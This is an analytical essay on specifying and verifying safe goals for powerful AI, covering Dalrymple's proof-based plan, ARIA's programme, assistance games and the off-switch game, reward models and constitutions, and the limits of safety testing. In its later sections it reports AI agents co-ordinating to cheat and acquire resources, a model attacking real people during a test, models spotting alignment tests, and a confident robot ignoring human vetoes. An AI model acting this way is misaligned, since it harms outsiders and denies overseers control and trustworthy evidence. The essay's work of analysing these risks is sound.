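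This also removes the usual cause of siren worlds. The planner searches for plans that satisfy the specification, so making a bad future look good to an inspector does not help a plan get chosen. Dalrymple would still use some trial and error, showing people simulated consequences, but only to reveal rules they had forgotten. For instance, the owner of the hot-water tank might see a simulation in which bacteria grow in lukewarm water, and add a minimum temperature.

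However, a planner can cause a catastrophe without deceiving anyone if the specification lacks the rule that would stop it. Checkmate has a short definition because it depends only on what is on the board, while "catastrophe" has no such boundary. Auditors can read every line of a specification and still not notice that a rule is missing.

Dalrymple tries to reduce the damage a missing rule could do. He would cap the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98 per cent, so Mickey's broom would earn nothing extra by flooding the workshop. Because a cap alone doesn't favour mild plans over extreme ones, he adds a penalty for changing the world from how it would have gone without powerful AI. He also wants a timer that shuts the system down after a fixed period, which would let people change course and make long-term schemes for gaining power less useful.

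The AI could reduce the penalty by forcing people to behave as predicted. Dalrymple would prevent this by keeping the world model largely agnostic about human decisions. He argues that the AI would then best limit the greatest possible departure by leaving people alone. One reader asked how such an AI could do anything useful, since supplying clean water would change people's lives in countless small ways. The discussion below the post doesn't resolve this.

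The same reader proposed an especially hard catastrophe to specify, in which AI-generated persuasion leaves everyone effectively insane. A rule against it would have to distinguish manipulation from good arguments, which might require a complete account of human values. The reply was that the planner would never argue with people about values. It would only give the verifier a proof that a small control program meets the specification. This seems a good answer for a program that runs a waterworks, but it wouldn't help with an AI whose job is to talk to people. According to the reply, somebody could also still misuse the planner by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language.

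### Karnofsky's 90 per cent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that no amount of checking would make it safe to switch on a superintelligent maximiser. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reprints the passage. He supposed that the Singularity Institute had a formal argument for the safety of its AI's goal function, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that switching the AI on would turn out as badly as switching on an unsafe one.

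Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for this figure, but he gave several reasons. The formula might fail to capture the programmers' values, or it might capture them correctly and the values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Even if the goal were safe, the AI's model of the world might be wrong, and the error might not appear until the AI had changed its surroundings a great deal. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and learn from the results, and switching on the AI would risk the world on an untested theory.

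He quoted a comparison by Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography. Dai feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in the definition of safety it used. Dai wrote that both kinds of error happen often in cryptography, even after decades of research, and that proving an AI safe looked much harder.

Cryptography has clear examples of both flawed proofs and security definitions that omit a real attack. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a method of preparing messages for encryption, with a claimed proof that it was secure against a strong kind of attack. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof about six years later. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. The usual definitions of security didn't mention time, so even a flawless proof would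 not have revealed the problem.

Computers can now check proofs line by line, which largely deals with errors like the one Shoup found but doesn't help with errors like the one Kocher exploited. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. These attacks support Karnofsky's worry about wrong world models.

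Karnofsky's figure of 90 per cent is less extreme than it sounds. If there were four independent ways to fail, each would need a probability of only about 44 per cent to produce that total. But cryptographers choose their definitions knowing that opponents will attack the system, and most of their mistakes are discovered when somebody breaks a system, which others then repair. The comparison with cryptography is therefore strongest on the lack of feedback, the point Karnofsky emphasised most.

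That criticism applies less to Dalrymple's plan than to the goal function Karnofsky had in mind, because the plan gives the AI limited tasks for fixed periods, after which people can correct the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a backup system if they don't match. These measures provide feedback about mistakes that people survive, but they can't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

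One commenter replied to Karnofsky that not trying to make an AI safe would be even worse, because the result would almost certainly be unsafe. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, reducing the chance of disaster from near certainty to 90 per cent would be well worth the effort, but it would be a terrible reason to switch one on if people could wait. Karnofsky saw another option, which was to build tools that report plans. Other commenters worried that a near miss could be worse than extinction. One thought the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to attempt a good one and get a plus or minus sign wrong.

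### Why undecidability doesn't rule out proof

Rice's theorem, a computer science result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out the whole approach. It applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property. Never causing a catastrophe looks like a property of this kind.

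No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open the floodgates of a dam. If one could, it could also tell whether any given calculation will finish, because we could write a program that runs the calculation and then opens the gates, and check whether that program ever opens them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

Designers can still use an imperfect checker, as long as it never approves an unsafe program. The proof about the hot-water tank, for example, gives a definite answer about one particular program. The checker can return "not proved" for any number of others, so it will reject some programs that are in fact safe. A self-improving AI could work within this limit by building only successors that come with a proof, though it might have to pass over better ones.

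The practical difficulty is more serious than the theoretical one. A reader of Dalrymple's list doubted that any verifier could handle the enormous number of states in a realistic world model. Dalrymple's side replied that a verifier can group states together and still produce a correct bound on the risk in finite time. But a tighter bound takes more computing, and they don't expect existing methods to scale well without powerful AI to help search for proofs. If the bound is too loose to justify using the plan, the plan isn't carried out, and the failure is "a flop rather than a foom". A safety check should fail this way, but a verifier that approved nothing would be useless, and developers would be tempted to do without it.

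People have proved important properties of real programs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps applications apart. Proofcraft (2026), which works on seL4's proofs, announced in August that it had proved that seL4 prevents applications from learning information without authorisation when it runs on AArch64, a common family of processors. The result depends on a published list of assumptions.

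### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put Dalrymple's ideas into practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that he directed from its start in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the proofs. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

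The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had cancelled a plan to train specialised models because AI had improved faster than he expected and ordinary models would probably soon match them. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for those models went to software tools instead. She also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

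By December 2026, the results of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme were mostly preparatory. Its main page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification that teams are still building and testing. One team had interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA had dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chosen eight cybersecurity projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of the theoretical projects had closed and others were still running. Together, the theoretical projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs.

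The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it's too early to judge it. The change of course is better evidence about the speed of AI development and the politics of regulation than about whether the method works. But people can write fairly exact specifications in cybersecurity, so success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can specify "no catastrophe".

### Proofs get cheaper

Until recently, the proof itself was the main obstacle. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4 took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines. AI has changed this quickly. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, but only 27 per cent in another.

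In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind proved that code from the messaging service Signal has several important security properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. They checked the code down to the instructions the processor runs. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

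Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise, and say that a basic proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. In the Signal project, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor's behaviour and state what the agents had to prove. An AI helped write the specifications under human guidance. If those lines are wrong, the messages may be insecure even if the proof is valid.

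Proofs prevent some of the cheating that programming agents are prone to. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. An agent can't pass by giving special treatment to the tested cases, but it can still exploit a badly chosen specification.

Ammann's letter shows how easily a specification can leave something out. Earlier in 2026, a team used AI to rewrite zlib, a program that compresses files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Users need that guarantee to know their files are safe. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the specification, which doesn't require compressed files to be smaller. This omission is easy to spot because people know what compression is for. A specification of "no catastrophe" would be far longer, and its writers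 would have no equally simple purpose to check it against.

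## Goals learned from people instead of written down

People who write a specification may leave out a crucial rule. A machine that watched people and asked them questions might learn that rule without anybody writing it down. Designers would then write down how the machine learns its goal instead of the goal itself, so nobody would need to find a written goal that is not catastrophic.

### A robot that doesn't know its goal

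Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot share one goal function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior, which is a list of possible goal functions with a probability for each. It treats the person's behaviour as evidence about which function is right, and picks the action with the highest expected score across the whole list.

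Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and assumes that people reach for their favourite nine times in ten. After seeing the owner reach for coffee once, it is 90 per cent sure that the owner prefers coffee. After a second time, it is about 99 per cent sure.

This robot is still a maximiser, but the person knows more than it does about what scores well, so the robot has a reason to pay attention to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to answer Omohundro's prediction that a robot with almost any goal would try to stop people from switching it off.

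### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan without giving anyone a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to the person. Or it can wait and let the person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20.

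| Choice | Score if the plan is good | Score if the plan is bad | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a well-informed person decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is the best choice because the person will veto the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. If $U$ is the plan's unknown worth to the person, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

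The left side is the expected score when a well-informed person decides, and the right side is the best expected score the robot can get by deciding alone. They are equal only if the robot is certain that the plan does no harm or certain that it does no good. In every other case the left side is larger, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working. Its designers don't have to give it a bonus for obeying. Such a bonus left Soares's broom with no reason to keep its switch working.

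The robot may still wait for a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8-12e$, so the robot waits as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that the robot can hold any beliefs about what the plan is worth, not just the two possibilities used here.

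### When the robot stops asking

The robot defers because it is uncertain, and it becomes less uncertain as it learns. The next table shows what happens to the same plan as the robot grows more confident that the plan is good. The fallible person makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time.

| Robot's probability that the plan is bad | Act at once | Let a perfect judge decide | Let the fallible person decide | Probability that the plan is bad, after the fallible person vetoes it |
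|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 7.40 | 83% |
| 5% | 8.50 | 9.50 | 8.98 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 2% |

Once the robot's probability that the plan is bad falls below about 2.6 per cent, it does better by acting without asking. If the person says no, the robot attributes the objection to error. If that probability is 1 per cent, for example, a veto raises it to only 16 per cent, so going ahead still has an expected score of about 5. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a robot that has learned all it can from people no longer has a reason to heed their objections.

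Defenders can reply that a good assistant should sometimes ignore its off switch. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery, for example, should ignore the toddler's hand on the switch. That is a good answer if the robot is right about what people want, but ignoring the switch is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong.

Suppose the robot's prior contains only two possible goals. Its plan is worth 10 under one and 5 under the other, but is really worth −20 for a reason the designers never thought of. When somebody reaches for the off switch, both hypotheses imply that the person is making a mistake, so the robot carries on. More evidence wouldn't help, because the robot can only shift probability between the goals on its list. Ryan Carey described several cases in which an error in the programmed goal functions removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. He suggested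 that shutdown should depend on one small part of the program that people can verify, so that it would still work if the rest of the program was wrong.

The designers must also tell the robot how behaviour reflects what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the robot cannot learn this from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. Somebody who always picks tea may like tea and choose sensibly, or may like coffee and always choose the opposite of what they want. Both theories predict the same behaviour and are about equally simple. People reject the second theory because of what they already know about each other, but the robot will have that knowledge only if someone supplies it.

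So an assistance game still requires people to write down the prior and the model of human behaviour exactly. This is easier than writing X in one respect, since evidence will correct a prior that gives the true goal too low a probability, unless the prior leaves that goal out entirely.

### Updating the goal while the system runs

The information bound doesn't apply to a goal that can change during operation. Marklund and colleagues name three ways a system could keep learning what people want. The designer can comment on the system's actions as it works, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can pick up information about people's wishes directly from its environment.

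In the toy case with a billion labels, an agent that could ask after the draw would need about 4 bits instead of 4 billion, which means at least four yes-or-no answers. If the agent met 10,000 new kinds of situation a day and each answer took a person ten seconds, four answers per situation would take about 111 hours a day. That is the work of 14 full-time people, which a large company could easily afford.

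This calculation assumes that people understand what the agent is asking, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about Karnofsky's tool. The agent also has to ask before it does anything irreversible, and it needs a reason to accept the answers. A maximiser with a fixed goal would resist an update to that goal for the same reason the chess robot resists learning to value checkers. The robot in the off-switch game, however, accepts an update as long as it remains unsure what people want.

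A system scored on what people say they want can gain by influencing what they say. In an assistance game, it gains nothing that way, because its score depends on what the person really wants, and a misleading answer only makes that harder to discover. But people's wants change, partly in response to the technology they use. A system that counts their later wants could raise its score by changing them, which might produce Muehlhauser and Helm's population of people who desire only to lie on the ground.

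### Ratings and constitutions

AI companies already train their models on people's preferences, using methods much cruder than an assistance game. They first train a neural network to predict text by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They then train it further to score highly on the kind of reward model that Gao and colleagues studied, freeze the parameters, and release the network.

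The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and commonly uses the formula

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The finished reward model is an exact rule for scoring answers, so it is a kind of X, although nobody wrote it or can read it.

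In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method that replaces many of the human ratings with a model's judgements about which answer better follows a list of written principles, called a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 has a few absolute rules, but mostly explains what Anthropic hopes for and why, and relies on the model's judgement. A constitution is written in ordinary English, doesn't assign numbers to outcomes, and depends for its effect on how a model interprets it, so it is not a goal function.

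A constitution of 25,000 words takes up only about 150 kilobytes, but the model interprets it using what it learned from many terabytes of human writing. This dependence is also the constitution's great advantage. Nobody has to define "harm" as a pattern of activity in the nervous system, because the model has seen the word in millions of contexts. The drawback is that there is no exact statement of the goal to examine. People found the flaw in reward and compression by asking what would score highest, but they can't ask this about a model whose goal, if it has one, is spread over billions of parameters.

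### Does the information bound apply to trained systems?

Marklund and colleagues say that their results cover any objective produced by current industrial methods, including one that a neural network learns from ratings or derives from a constitution. This seems to conflict with their statement that today's systems, which companies train for a limited time and then release with frozen parameters, do not explicitly optimise an objective when in use.

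The first statement is about the goal, which needs the same number of bits whether those bits are supplied as code, ratings or principles. The second is about the trained system. The theorem assumes a fully informed maximiser, but a frozen model comes from a search for high scores that stopped early. When somebody uses the model, it just produces the next piece of text or the next action.

If training rewarded the coding agent on the power grid for reducing outages, it may have learned to loosen safety thresholds, and it will keep that habit after the company freezes it. But it won't necessarily keep looking for more extreme ways to reduce outages, as a maximiser would. Marklund and colleagues note that some researchers fear frozen systems may still behave as if they were optimising a goal, and they leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

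But freezing gives little reassurance about a self-improving AI, because a system that retrains itself or builds its successor isn't frozen. If the system trains its successor to score as highly as possible on a fixed measure, the whole process begins to resemble the agent in the theorem.

### Will capable systems acquire fixed goals?

In a 2022 post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why so many arguments about AI assume a mind built around a single goal that never changes. People are the most intelligent agents we know of, and they don't work like that. They use their intelligence to reconsider their goals as well as to pursue them. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a mind with a fixed goal is possible, but that is no reason to expect training to produce one.

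Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that developers have far more influence over a network than anyone has over a person or an animal, because training can adjust every connection inside it. They also expected a network to learn ordinary moral judgements early, before it was capable of elaborate deception, because human writing is full of such judgements.

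In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that most current language models are fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and that of an average person, he thinks it would be close and he would probably choose Claude. Yet he remains very worried about future systems. In a reply to the post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter objects that the methods behind today's systems have already provided evidence about the difficult part, since they produced intelligence that doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. The commenter thinks it would take a great deal of further selection to turn a benign starting point into something dangerous.

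The case for expecting fixed goals starts from the work that people want capable systems to do. Curing a disease, for example, may take years, and nobody can list the obstacles in advance, so a system that can do it must keep finding new approaches when old ones fail. This behaviour is close to maximising, whatever is going on inside the system. The system will also learn new facts and skills as it works, so it may end up quite different from the one that developers trained and tested. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject written for MIRI (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

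They expect training to produce the wrong goals because it rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. One system might give honest answers because it values honesty, and another because honest answers get good ratings. Both would get the same ratings, so training would not favour the first. Training might also make honesty a habit rather than part of the system's goal. The habit could then conflict with the goal, much as the urge to breathe conflicts with a decision to hold one's breath. If the habit kept getting in the way, the system might find a way around it.

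Yudkowsky and Soares support this in their 2025 book with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweet food instead of a desire to spread genes, and they later invented sweeteners with no calories. Pope has objected that evolution could only select genes, which then built brains, whereas training adjusts the network itself. This weakens the comparison but doesn't remove the underlying problem. Adjusting every connection helps only if developers can tell which adjustment would produce the goal they want, and they can judge that only from the network's behaviour.

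Claude, guided by a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, apparently without trying to gain power over anyone. This is good evidence that very difficult research doesn't always require a dangerous goal. But a proof, like a game of chess, requires nothing from outside the problem. Research that depends on money, laboratories and other people's permission would offer more reasons to seek power.

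In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares (posting as So8res) and Sabien (2026) describe how groups of OpenAI's agents co-ordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquired resources and internet access in the summer of 2026. This behaviour closely fits Omohundro's list of instrumental goals. But it served whatever task the agents were doing, so it doesn't show that they had one fixed goal.

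Present systems therefore seem to adopt a goal for one task, sometimes pursue it by alarming means, and then adopt another. Nostalgebraist's description fits them better than X does. But a capable enough system that kept a goal for only a week could still cause a catastrophe in that week, so the lack of a permanent goal is less reassuring than it first appears.

### Four reasons why testing is hard

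If nobody can read a system's goal, people have to judge the goal by what the system does. The outcome tests in earlier cases predict what a written goal would bring about, but here people test the system itself, and it may detect that it is being tested.

Karnofsky once thought that people could check a tool's plans before acting on them, but he gave four reasons for caution in his 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*.

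| Karnofsky's name for the problem | What could go wrong | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong | Training against bad behaviour may teach a system to hide it | The cyclist passed drug tests for years while doping |
| King Lear | A system may behave well only as long as people have power over it | Lear gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him, and they then turned on him |
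| Lab mice | Today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous | Researchers test on mice what they really want to know about people |
| First contact | Systems far more capable than people may do things nobody thought to test for | Nobody has experience of meeting a more advanced civilisation |

The lab mice problem has shrunk since Karnofsky wrote about it, because researchers can now directly study systems that break into computers and recognise many tests. These new abilities have made the Lance Armstrong problem worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, considered that it might be in an alignment test.

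Suppose testers watch a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. If they count every run, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases. If they count only the 40 runs in which it didn't consider that it might be in a test, the limit rises to about 7 per cent. Counting only those 40 runs is pessimistic, because in the others the model may have dismissed the possibility or behaved as it would have anyway. But testers can't easily tell whether it did.

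The King Lear problem has changed least. It is too dangerous to observe how a model behaves when it could really take control, and convincing simulations of that situation become harder to build as models get better at detecting them.

### What bad behaviour in a test reveals

Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that testers should not excuse bad behaviour because of the same suspicion, even though a model that believes its victims are imaginary may not intend any harm. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

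*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, as it had in the real incident, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

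Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation will do the same harm as one that is indifferent to harm. Tests are therefore much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. They are still valuable for the rival view, which relies on rejecting bad candidates, because a company can refuse to release a model that attacks strangers in a test.

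Companies can also make a test unreliable by training their models on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

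### How one company argues that its models are safe

No single test is decisive, so companies combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument with eight main claims about the danger from models whose goals differ from what people intended. Among other things, it claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment.

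The claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Separately, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How strongly they support "very unlikely" together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose we start with even odds, and each kind of evidence is three times as probable if the model is safe. Four independent kinds reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1 per cent. If all four share a flaw and together provide no more information than one, the probability falls only to 25 per cent. Models' ability to recognise tests could be such a flaw, at least for evidence from observing their behaviour, and Anthropic lists it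 among the report's limitations.

Anthropic also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The commentary adds that the company's best tests of whether its models can automate AI research no longer measure much, because the models have reached the top of the scale.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards had solved the problem. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that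 its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove any part of it. They state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This arrangement is not ideal, but it would be more likely to lead to softened criticism than to invented criticism, so the criticism that remains deserves some weight.

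In an earlier review in 2025, METR relied on similar grounds when it agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not have made obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

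A verdict that depends on a model's limited capability is useful for deciding whether to release that model, but it is of little use in judging the claim about X, which concerns a system that keeps becoming more capable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, calling current work alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees in the same article that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Companies can repeat their tests for each new model as long as people decide when the next one appears. A self-improving AI could change substantially between tests, and the earlier result would then be out of date.
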